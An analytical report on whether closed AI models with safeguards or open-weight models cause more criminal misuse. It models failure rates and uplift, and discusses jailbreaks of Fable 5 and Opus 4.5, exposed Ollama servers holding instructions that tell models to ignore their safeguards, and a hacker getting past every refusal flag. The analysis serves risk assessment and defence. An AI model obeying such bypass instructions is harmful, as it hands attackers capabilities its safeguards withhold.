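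This is direct evidence that some criminals use a less capable model because it will reliably help them. If they are typical, a_open is larger than a_closed. But ReliaQuest's announcement doesn't include a count of users, and people who complain on a forum may not be typical. The company also sells defences against AI-assisted attacks, although that gives it no obvious reason to favour one kind of model over the other.

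Some criminals still pay for closed models. ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) describes "higher-trust" AI accounts offered on criminal forums for $140 to $600. AI assistants that copy the name of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, cost $15 to $50 a month.

Biasini and ReliaQuest could both be right, even though they seem to disagree about whether safeguards work. Talos collected logs from people using closed models, most of whom were getting help. The forum posts came from people the same models had refused. Suppose safeguards stop 60 of 100 criminals, who all move to open models and complain online. A researcher who looks only at the other 40 will think the safeguards are useless, and one who reads only the complaints will think they are very strong.

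Many open models without safeguards are available. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) found about 7,000 on Hugging Face by searching for two common labels. In July 2026, ThreatDown found over 6,000 using five labels and counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. The searches used different methods, so the lower number doesn't mean the supply shrank.

Probably few of those downloads are for crime. Novelists, researchers and people annoyed by refusals use these models too, and one person or program can download the same file many times. But if even one download in 10,000 were for a crime, that would be 2,200 such downloads a month. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the download count could reflect very little criminal use or a great deal.

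A criminal can use an open model without downloading it, by sending requests to someone else's computer. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, a program for using open models privately. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the researchers found about 175,000 exposed computers in 130 countries. A stranger could use one for spam or phishing while the owner paid for the electricity.

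Nearly half of the computers let the model use other software, and at least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. But the study measured what criminals could do with these computers and didn't document any crimes committed with them. Most of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They might write good phishing emails, but they would be much less useful for a long attack than the large open models that nearly match Claude at hacking.

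The evidence of actual harm is stronger for open image models. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online. The foundation has observed that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the models run offline, where few people can detect what the offenders are doing. A better model adds little harm in this kind of crime, so offenders have little reason to accept the risk of using a closed one.

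### Closed models under another name

Some criminals use a closed model without knowing it. A criminal service called Xanthorox advertised itself as a custom AI that ran on its own servers and could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google then shut down the accounts it had linked to the service.

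The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that most criminal AI services don't have a model of their own. They use open models with extra training, bypasses of closed models, or a new interface on top of a commercial service. ThreatDown also traced some of the most active criminal tools to mainstream AI companies. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets now sell AI-powered hacking services as well as the models themselves.

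A criminal who builds a service on a closed model needs API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Google describes a thriving market in stolen keys. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks do little to stop this, because the key belongs to a real customer who has already passed them.

These services make it harder to count the users of closed and open models. If 500 criminals subscribe to a service that runs on five stolen keys, the AI company sees five accounts and undercounts the closed model's users by a factor of 100. If a researcher asks the 500 what they use, many will say an independent model, and the researcher may count them as users of an open one.

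A shared service also gives the closed model's developer an advantage. When the developer finds the five accounts, it can cut off all 500 criminals at once, at least until the service's owner buys more keys.

### How equal misuse can produce unequal counts

Investigators rarely see private use of an open model directly. They may find signs of AI in an attacker's code, such as its structure or the style of its comments, but ReliaQuest notes that these signs are meaningful only in context. The signs may also suggest AI use without revealing which model was used.

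Suppose 1,000 attackers use a closed model and 1,000 use an open one. The closed model's developer detects 30 percent of the attackers who use its model and publishes every case, while investigators identify the open model in 1 percent of the attacks that involve it. The public record would then contain 300 cases for the closed model and 10 for the open one, so closed models would seem to account for 97 percent of misuse when they actually account for half.

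Working backwards from public cases to the number of attackers is much harder, because nobody knows whether investigators really identify the open model 1 percent of the time. The table uses the same 310 public cases. If the developer detects 30 percent of its attackers, 1,000 people used the closed model, and the table shows how many used the open model at different identification rates. The break-even failure rate applies if the closed model's help is three times as harmful as the open model's and monitoring stops nobody.

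| Share of open-model attackers whom investigators identify | Attackers who used the open model | Attackers who used the closed model | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | Above 100% |

Based on the public record, a closed model could do more harm than a weaker model with fewer safeguards if its own safeguards fail for 8 percent of attackers, or it could do less harm even if they fail every time. A longer list of closed-model cases wouldn't resolve this, because the uncertainty is about the cases missing from the record.

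The bias also varies between closed models. A company that investigates misuse thoroughly and publishes what it finds will seem to have more criminals among its customers than one that never looks. Anthropic's list of cases is long partly because it has a team that searches for them.

### The disclosures of October 2026

PHP2Shell, disclosed in October 2026, was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026).

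Closed models helped defenders find the PHP flaws. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, credits two security companies, Calif and Wiz, and says they used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI said only that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two flaws, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026).

For one of the flaws, AI's main contribution was to show that it was dangerous. Silcock writes that a security audit had found it in 2024, but nobody fixed it because nobody could work out how to exploit it. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that Calif built working exploits with AI's help earlier this year.

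*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But details leaked before the fix was ready. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports a surge in attempted attacks, and Silcock notes that some attackers were exploiting the flaws before the fix came out on 21 October. None of these accounts identifies a model the attackers used. Some attackers may have used AI to turn the leaked details into an attack, and others may have copied someone else's attack.

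The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Whittaker concludes that website owners largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. The British government took 32 services offline, but *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) describes this as mostly a precaution while staff installed the patch. Dowling also describes a GitLab flaw that had the highest possible severity score and had existed since 2014, but doesn't name a model that found it.

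At the end of the month, Mowshowitz (2026) thought in *AI #192* that there had been no major damage because people testing security, not criminals, had carried out most of the important hacks so far. Mowshowitz expected this to change eventually.

The totals for the year are no better as a measure of misuse. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. A disclosure usually means someone has reported a flaw so that others can fix it. If AI helps defenders find flaws before criminals do, disclosures will rise while the danger falls.

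The number of flaws that attackers actually exploit is more relevant. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 11 to 18. Google's researchers found that the rise came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, not from many previously unknown ones. They thought AI might be helping attackers study patches to work out the flaws behind them.

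GLM-5.3 can't be responsible for most of this increase, although it is skilled at building exploits. Its weights became public only around the end of those eight months, and monthly disclosures had already doubled by August, from 5,045 in January to 10,740. Earlier open models and closed models could have contributed. GLM-5.3 may have had more effect from September onwards, but October's disclosures don't show that it did.

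### From recorded cases to a, q and d

The records show that both closed and open models have many criminal users, but not what share of attackers turns to each (a). Some attackers use both, like the one in the Talos logs who switched to an open model after a closed one refused. That person counts toward both a_closed and a_open, so blocking them on the closed model didn't prevent the harm.

A better estimate of *a* would need a sample that doesn't depend on an AI company's monitoring. The police could check every computer they seize from hackers for both cloud logs and private models, and publish the totals. The sample would still under-represent careful criminals, but it could include private use.

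The records give a little more information about q, because they show that safeguards on widely available closed models fail often enough for attackers to run large operations. But they give only the numerator of q. Fifty attackers who got help could be 5 percent of 1,000 who tried or half of 100. AI companies could estimate the denominator from the requests they refuse, though one person may have several accounts and some attackers never try because they expect a refusal.

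Some attempts at misuse succeed only in part. Google describes a Chinese group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research for its attacks. Gemini refused when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules. Whether this case counts towards q depends on how much the refused part mattered.

The records are especially misleading about d, the chance that a provider stops an attacker in time. Anthropic stopped the activity in every case it described, but it could describe only the cases it caught, not any it missed. Many of the attackers had already stolen data by the time they were stopped. A ban at that point can prevent further crimes, but it doesn't count towards d for the earlier ones.

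Faster attacks lower d. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a developer takes ten days on average to notice an attacker, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, it would catch 88 percent of attackers who need three weeks but only about 1 percent of those who need three hours. Cutting the average to one day would raise the share of three-hour attackers caught to only 12 percent.

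None of these records measures u. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it can't observe what the same people would have done without Claude. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before AI agents could do the work. Calculating r would also require knowing what the attackers would have achieved with an open model, which can't be learned from records of what they did with Claude.

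## How long a failure lasts: repair, withdrawal and permanent release

A developer can repair a closed model's safeguards, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A comparison at a single moment leaves out this difference. An analyst can include it by multiplying the harm each model does in a month by the number of months the harm lasts.

Suppose an open model without safeguards causes 1 unit of harm a month, and attackers use it for 24 months. A closed model gives 20 times as much uplift, 10 percent of attackers get past its safeguards, and the developer fixes the bypass after two weeks. While the bypass works, the closed model causes 2 units of harm a month, twice as much as the open one. But it causes only 1 unit in total, compared with 24 from the open model. The bypass would have to work for 12 months for the two models to cause equal harm.

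The table shows how long a bypass would have to last to do as much harm as the open model does in 24 months. The time is much shorter when more attackers can use the bypass.

| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | Closed model gives 20 times the uplift | Closed model gives 5 times the uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 12 months | 4 years |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
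| 100% | 5 weeks | 4.8 months |

These figures assume a single bypass. If attackers found a new one every month, and each lasted two weeks, the closed model in the first example would cause 1 unit of harm a month, the same as the open model. If new bypasses keep appearing, a model can therefore remain dangerous even when its developer fixes each one quickly.

Secret bypasses can last longer than public ones, because the developer has to discover a bypass before repairing it. If the more capable model gives attackers 20 times the uplift of the weaker one, a method that 1 percent of attackers use secretly for a year causes 2.4 units of harm, slightly more than the roughly 2.3 units from a method that half of all attackers use for one week.

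Repairing a closed model's safeguards doesn't take back help that attackers already have. Someone who built a software exploit while the safeguards could be bypassed can keep using it until the software's maker fixes the flaw, so any estimate of the model's uplift has to include what attackers do with its help after the repair.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a bypass of a closed model as an emergency. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass two days after the release, on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury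 Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

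According to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, though other accounts give 16 June. Anyone could then download a model only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, while Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable even to defenders. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without an agreement by Tuesday.

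On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against Amazon's method, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than four days before it was withdrawn for about 18 days.

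### The dispute over severity

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused and that officials had then acted "reluctantly". On the day of the order, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

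Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked for the same help that defenders need. Anthropic had chosen to give her the report, but it didn't choose every expert who supported it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also thought the findings didn't look unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). People familiar with Amazon's concerns said that the bypass got Fable 5 to write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand and repair flaws, but an attacker can use one as the start of an exploit.

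An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Much of the disagreement arose because officials were worried about everything the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic was describing the small part this bypass had unlocked.

The officials' fear was reasonable if a narrow bypass could lead to a broad one. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that attackers could extend Amazon's method enough for a tenth of them to get the model's full help. With the rates in the first example, leaving Fable 5 online for those 18 days would have added 0.12 units of expected harm. GLM-5.2, at 1 unit a month, would have added 0.6 units in the same time. Fable 5 would have matched that only if the chance of a broad bypass had been 50 percent.

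The withdrawal could have been right even on these invented numbers, because the government had no way to stop the larger harm. But Fable 5's customers lost the model, and Sivesind describes the shutdown as an unplanned 15-day outage for companies that had built Mythos into their work.

The order also left Anthropic's older models in service. Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, on which 0DIN had found 91 working bypasses, compared with 11 on Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 gives three times as much uplift as Opus 4.8, and its safeguards fail for 5 percent of attackers, compared with 20 percent for Opus 4.8. An attacker who would have tried only Fable 5, and switches to Opus 4.8 after the withdrawal, does more expected harm, because 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 is more than 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. If the attacker would have tried both models, withdrawing one can only reduce the harm.

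### Three readings of the same month

People who think the stronger closed model is more dangerous can point out that a safeguard failure in the most capable model is most likely to give attackers something new. On this view, officials were right to judge Fable 5 by its full ability and not to wait for proof that the bypass was serious. But the same episode shows how quickly a closed model's harm can stop, since the model that worried officials most was offline within nine hours of the first phone call.

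Saxe drew the opposite conclusion, and thought GLM-5.2 was the real emergency. Providers of closed models kept logs, which an investigator could later use to see an attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had limited attackers' use of AI agents. With GLM-5.2, they could avoid it by running the model on eight data-centre chips in a warehouse. Meanwhile, the government had taken Mythos away from defenders.

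A provider's logs haven't deterred everyone, as Anthropic's records of misuse show, but they can help the police find an attacker months after a successful bypass. Nobody keeps such logs for a privately run copy of a model.

Judged only by the harm it added, the bypass gave little reason for an emergency if Anthropic was right about what other models could do. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over bypasses this narrow would essentially halt all new releases by the leading companies. GLM-5.2 is more worrying by the same measure, because attackers previously had no private model that could handle long hacking tasks so well. But once GLM-5.2 was available, any later leak from Fable 5 added less harm than it would have a week earlier.

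### What a head start is worth

Restricting a model can prevent harm even if an equally capable open model is certain to arrive. Suppose an unprotected strong model would cause 20 units of harm a month, and the open models already available cause 1. If the developer keeps the strong model closed for five months and nobody gets past its safeguards, the delay prevents 19 units a month, or 95 in total. Defenders can also use those months to repair software, which reduces the harm after the open model comes out.

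This was the idea behind Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products. Sivesind puts the eventual number at about 200 organisations.

More partners can repair more software, but each one is another place where access could leak. Herrera and Nolan report that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic said it complied quickly. According to the Washington Post, officials suspected one of the new partners, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China.

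Critics thought that open models had already made the restriction pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. According to Sivesind, Amodei said in May that defenders had perhaps 6 to 12 months before similar capability became widely available. Sivesind argues that it arrived in less than six weeks, with GLM-5.2.

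That date is too early. Sivesind relies on Semgrep's test, which compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, not Mythos, and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 far below Mythos Preview at building exploits. Uren also accepted that attackers couldn't just ask an open model to run a whole campaign. GLM-5.3 did come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it wasn't released until August. Amodei's estimate was still too long, but the restriction gave defenders four to five months from the April announcement.

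The amount of harm those months prevented depends on how bad an open release in April would have been. If Lambert was right that the world would have been more or less fine, the delay prevented far less harm than the 19 units a month in the example.

The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. But it objects that governments and companies may spend the time controlling access instead of improving security. It points out that the Trump administration tightened control over Anthropic's models in the same year that it proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

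### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A head start helps less if defenders can't make repairs as fast as the model finds flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 8 October the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in important open-source software, but its staff had been able to check only about 6,000.

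VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6 percent, which is misleadingly low. Staff had checked only a fifth of the findings by October, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the repair doesn't appear on the list.

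EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later and better count, with confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by the end of November, or about 12 percent. If all 629 came after the April announcement, maintainers made about 80 repairs a month. At that rate they would need more than four and a half years to fix the rest, but they had less than five months before GLM-5.3.

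However, the count gives every flaw equal weight, and repairing a few widely used programs may prevent most of the harm. Glasswing's partners found 271 vulnerabilities in an early version of Firefox, and Mozilla can send a repair to all of the browser's 200 million users. But a flaw in an old security camera may go unrepaired for years because nobody updates the camera.

VulnCheck also counts 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public vulnerability catalogue, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It considers the findings underwhelming, and attackers may have had little interest in most of these flaws. But the number exploited would also be low if defenders had fixed the dangerous ones in time, which was the project's purpose.

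Giving more people access to the model won't fix this by itself. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access, but experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the bottleneck. Anthropic also began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. According to VulnCheck, this leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and curl's rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports. Checking mistaken reports takes time that maintainers could spend repairing real flaws.

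Repairs also become riskier once attackers have a capable open model. Ament and colleagues warn that published fixes from projects like Glasswing can show attackers where to look, and GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's fixes into attacks before users received the update. Few attackers could do this before August, so a fix that reached users in July was safer than the same fix would have been in September. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

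### Bypasses without a quick repair

Anthropic had a new filter ready within 18 days, but Amazon's method was narrow. The filter also made Fable 5 flag harmless programming requests more often. A broader bypass might exploit something the model needs for ordinary work, so blocking it would make the model much less useful. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise the rating of a bypass that will take a long time to fix.

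If no quick repair exists, the developer can limit the harm by withdrawing the model. How long the failure lasts then depends on how soon someone notices the bypass and how willing the company is to lose customers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and said after the June episode that it was creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of bypass, such as one attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. That promise does not commit Anthropic to withdrawing the model whenever a serious bypass appears.

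A repair to the newest model may also do nothing for older ones. Uren describes the records of the hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models from late 2025, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every flag. Herrera and Nolan report that in the first week Fable 5 was offline, the head of the security company ThreatLocker used a less powerful Claude model to build working ransomware in a demonstration.

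Uren thinks the hacker could now automate the same attacks with Qwen 3.6, an open model that people can run on their own machines. If so, withdrawing Opus 4.5 today would prevent little of this kind of crime, though it would have prevented more in the months before a comparable open model existed. The developer of a closed model can also add its new filters to old models instead of withdrawing them, but the extra filters cost money to run and block more legitimate work.

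### When an open model's harm fades

Z.ai acknowledged in August that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights, according to Axios. But the harm from an open model can fall even though its weights remain permanently available, because software makers repair the flaws it can find and attackers move to newer models.

If better defences halve the monthly harm from both models in the first example every six months, the open model does about 8 units of harm over two years instead of 24. If the closed model's bypass opens at the start, when defences are weakest, its harm matches the open model's two-year total in about five and a half months instead of 12. A short early failure matters more when harm declines over time, because the open model does much less harm in its later months.

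A newer open model can also shorten the period in which an older one adds harm. GLM-5.3 overtook GLM-5.2 after about 11 weeks. If everyone switched then, GLM-5.2 stopped adding harm, and a bypass of the closed model in the example would add as much harm in total if it lasted about five weeks. But victims wouldn't be any safer, because attackers would have a better model.

Biological weapons are different because a software update can't protect people from them. Greenblatt estimated that open models able to help amateurs make such weapons would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, or a million over ten years if nothing changed. If companies that make DNA to order began checking their customers properly after two years, and this removed 80 percent of the risk, the ten-year total would be 360,000.

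By the same arithmetic, a closed model with twice the uplift would cause about 17,000 expected deaths if its safeguards failed for everyone for one month. That could be too low, because an attacker who saved complete laboratory instructions during that month could still use them years later, whereas an exploit usually stops working once someone repairs the flaw. Closing the bypass would still stop attackers who started later or who needed the model's advice throughout a long project. An open model would remain available to both.

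## How the answer changes with the assumed failure rate

When the other terms are equal, the closed model's harm divided by the open model's is q × r, where q is the campaign failure rate and r is the uplift ratio. The closed model does more harm if this product is above 1. A tenfold error in either q or r changes the product tenfold. Assuming that safeguards fail for 1 percent of attackers when they fail for 10 percent therefore distorts the result as much as assuming an uplift ratio of 5 when it is 50.

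The table gives the closed model's harm as a multiple of the open model's. Bold marks the cases where the closed model is worse.

| Campaign failure rate | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 50 | r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **2** |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1 | **5** | **20** |
| 50% | 1 | **5** | **25** | **100** |

The number with the widest plausible range, measured as the ratio of its highest value to its lowest, adds the most uncertainty to the result. If q could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent and r anywhere from 2 to 10, knowing r exactly would still leave a thousandfold range of answers, while knowing q exactly would leave a fivefold range.

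For fraud and other common crimes, r is probably so close to 1 that the closed model does less harm at almost any failure rate. For long attacks, r can be as uncertain as q. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack, which leaves its true success rate so uncertain that r could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 260. Anterola and colleagues give a similar warning about a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts, since its true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Testers can easily narrow the range for r by running both models another hundred times, but narrowing it for q takes people willing to spend weeks attacking the safeguards.

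### Why a rare failure can decide the result

Expected harm depends on the average failure rate, which can be much higher than the most likely one. Suppose r is 20, so the break-even rate is 5 percent. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that the safeguards fail for only 1 percent of attackers, and a 10 percent chance that a universal bypass spreads and they fail for everyone. The average failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9 percent, which is above the break-even rate.

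If the chance of a universal bypass is 10 percent, the closed model does about 2.2 times as much harm as the open one on average. It does a fifth as much harm without a bypass and 20 times as much with one. For the closed model to do less harm on average, the chance of a bypass would have to be below about 4 percent.

Fixing the bypass quickly can also reverse the result. If the developer fixed it after one month, and attackers arrived at a steady rate through the year, the failure rate for a bad year would be about 9 percent instead of 100 percent. The average failure rate would fall to 1.8 percent, and the closed model would cause a little over a third as much harm as the open one.

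Often an analyst knows only a range. Suppose q is somewhere between 0.1 and 100 percent, and is equally likely to be between 0.1 and 1 percent, between 1 and 10 percent, or between 10 and 100 percent. If the probability is even on a log scale throughout, the median is about 3 percent, but the mean is

(1 − 0.001) / ln(1000) ≈ 14.5%

When r is 20, the closed model's estimated harm is about 0.6 times the open model's if an analyst uses the median, and 2.9 times if they use the mean.

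About 90 percent of that mean comes from values of q above 10 percent. Extending the bottom of the range to 0.01 percent would lower the mean only to about 11 percent. Cutting the top of the range to 10 percent would lower it to about 2 percent, and the open model would then be worse. Evidence that a complete failure can't happen, or can't last, is therefore more useful than evidence that a low failure rate is even lower than people thought.

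Averaging r can lead to a different mistake. Suppose the closed model's uplift is 10 and the open model's is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1. Then r is either 1 or 100, with an average of 50.5, which would give a break-even rate of about 2 percent. But the open model's average uplift is 5.05, about half the closed model's, so the correct break-even rate is about 50 percent. An analyst can avoid this mistake by averaging the harm from each model before dividing.

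### What a clean test proves

If each attacker has a chance q of getting past the safeguards, the chance that 100 independent attackers all fail is (1 − q)^100, which is about 5 percent when q is 3 percent. By the usual statistical standard, a test with no successes in 100 attempts therefore can't rule out a safeguard failure rate of just under 3 percent. If r is 50, the break-even rate is 2 percent, so the closed model could do almost one and a half times as much harm as the open one even if every attack in the test failed.

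A developer needs about 3r failed campaigns in a row to rule out the break-even rate by the same standard. That is about 30 campaigns if r is 10, 150 if r is 50, and 600 if r is 200. Each must be a whole campaign with retries, because a hundred failed requests are weak evidence of how someone who makes a thousand would fare. If a campaign takes two weeks, 600 of them would take one tester 23 years.

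The 3 percent is an upper limit, and a best guess would be lower. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 100 failed campaigns would be 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. At that rate, with r at 50, the closed model would do about half as much harm as the open one.

Whether to use the upper limit or the average depends on the question. A developer who wants to show that one model is safe should generally use the upper limit. Clymer and colleagues suggest cautious assumptions in this case, though they warn that too much caution risks "crying wolf". But being cautious about only one model biases a comparison. An analyst who uses the highest plausible failure rate for the closed model and a mid-range estimate of the open model's uplift will make the open model look better than it is.

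Even the 3 percent limit is optimistic, because real attempts are rarely independent. If 100 testers use only ten different methods, the test may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts. If all ten attempts failed, the safeguards could still have a failure rate of 26 percent.

Attackers' chance of success can also rise after testing ends, because they drop methods that fail, build on ones that partly work, and copy each other. Clymer and colleagues point out that a release lets many more people look for bypasses, and that someone who means no harm may find one and share it. Suppose each person who looks has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a universal bypass. A team of 100 testers would have about a 90 percent chance of finding none, but if 10,000 users look after the release, at least one will almost certainly find one.

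A developer can make a clean result stronger evidence by choosing its testers carefully and paying them well. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the testers know at least as much about the safeguards as a criminal would, earn large sums for getting past them, and own no shares in the company. The developer also avoids training the safeguards on the testers' attacks, apart from the repairs it would make anyway, because the safeguards might then stop those testers but few other people.

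### When the best attackers also do the most harm

Multiplying the average failure rate by the average uplift understates the harm if the people most able to get past safeguards can also do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and 50 of them are experts.

| | 950 novices | 50 experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who get past the closed model's safeguards | 1% | 40% | 2.95% |
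| Uplift per person from the closed model | 1 | 20 | |
| Uplift per person from the open model | 0.2 | 2 | |
| Harm from the closed model | 9.5 | 400 | 409.5 |
| Harm from the open model | 190 | 100 | 290 |

The closed model does 1.4 times as much harm as the open one, because 20 experts account for nearly all of the closed model's harm. The averages suggest that it does only a fifth as much. Its average uplift is 6.7 times the open model's, so the break-even failure rate appears to be 15 percent, while its average failure rate is only about 3 percent.

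Using averages can also overstate the closed model's harm. If its uplift were 2 for a novice and only 0.5 for an expert, who could do most of the work alone, the averages would put its harm at about 57, when the true figure would be 29. Saxe's view that skilled teams can already break into any organisation they want would fit this case.

The answer may differ between crimes because AI helps with them in different ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that AI provides new capabilities for some kinds of attack, and speeds up work or lowers barriers to entry for others. Where AI mainly lowers barriers, most of the added harm comes from novices, whom safeguards are most likely to stop. But an average failure rate q is likely to be too low where AI mainly lets experts attack more targets.

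With the figures that Anterola and colleagues use for vetted access, a simple average of exposure is too low. They assume that the least skilled criminals would have 0.1 percent of the exposure they would have through a public API, while state hackers posing as legitimate customers would have 9 percent. Exposure averages about 0.11 percent across all the extra attacks in their model, but about 0.47 percent, more than four times as high, when the attacks are weighted by the harm they do.

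The estimate for an API with safety filters assumes the opposite pattern, with the most skilled attackers losing the most access. This is hard to reconcile with tests in which experts found far more bypasses than amateurs. If the most skilled attackers keep more of their access, the estimate understates the harm from sophisticated attacks.

### What published models of misuse assume

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the non-profit SaferAI and its partners, presents the most detailed published model of AI-assisted hacking. It assumes that attackers have complete access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open one, and so doesn't estimate a failure rate. In the formula used here, this sets q at 1 and d at 0. The results are therefore estimates of uplift, and would have to be adjusted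 for safeguards to estimate the harm from a protected model.

The researchers first estimated the yearly damage that each of nine kinds of attack would do without AI, using past cases and reports from security companies and governments. They then estimated how each factor in their formula would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's range.

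The human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the AI tasks got harder. Their combined estimate was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of its distribution, so looking only at typical values would miss much of the expected harm.

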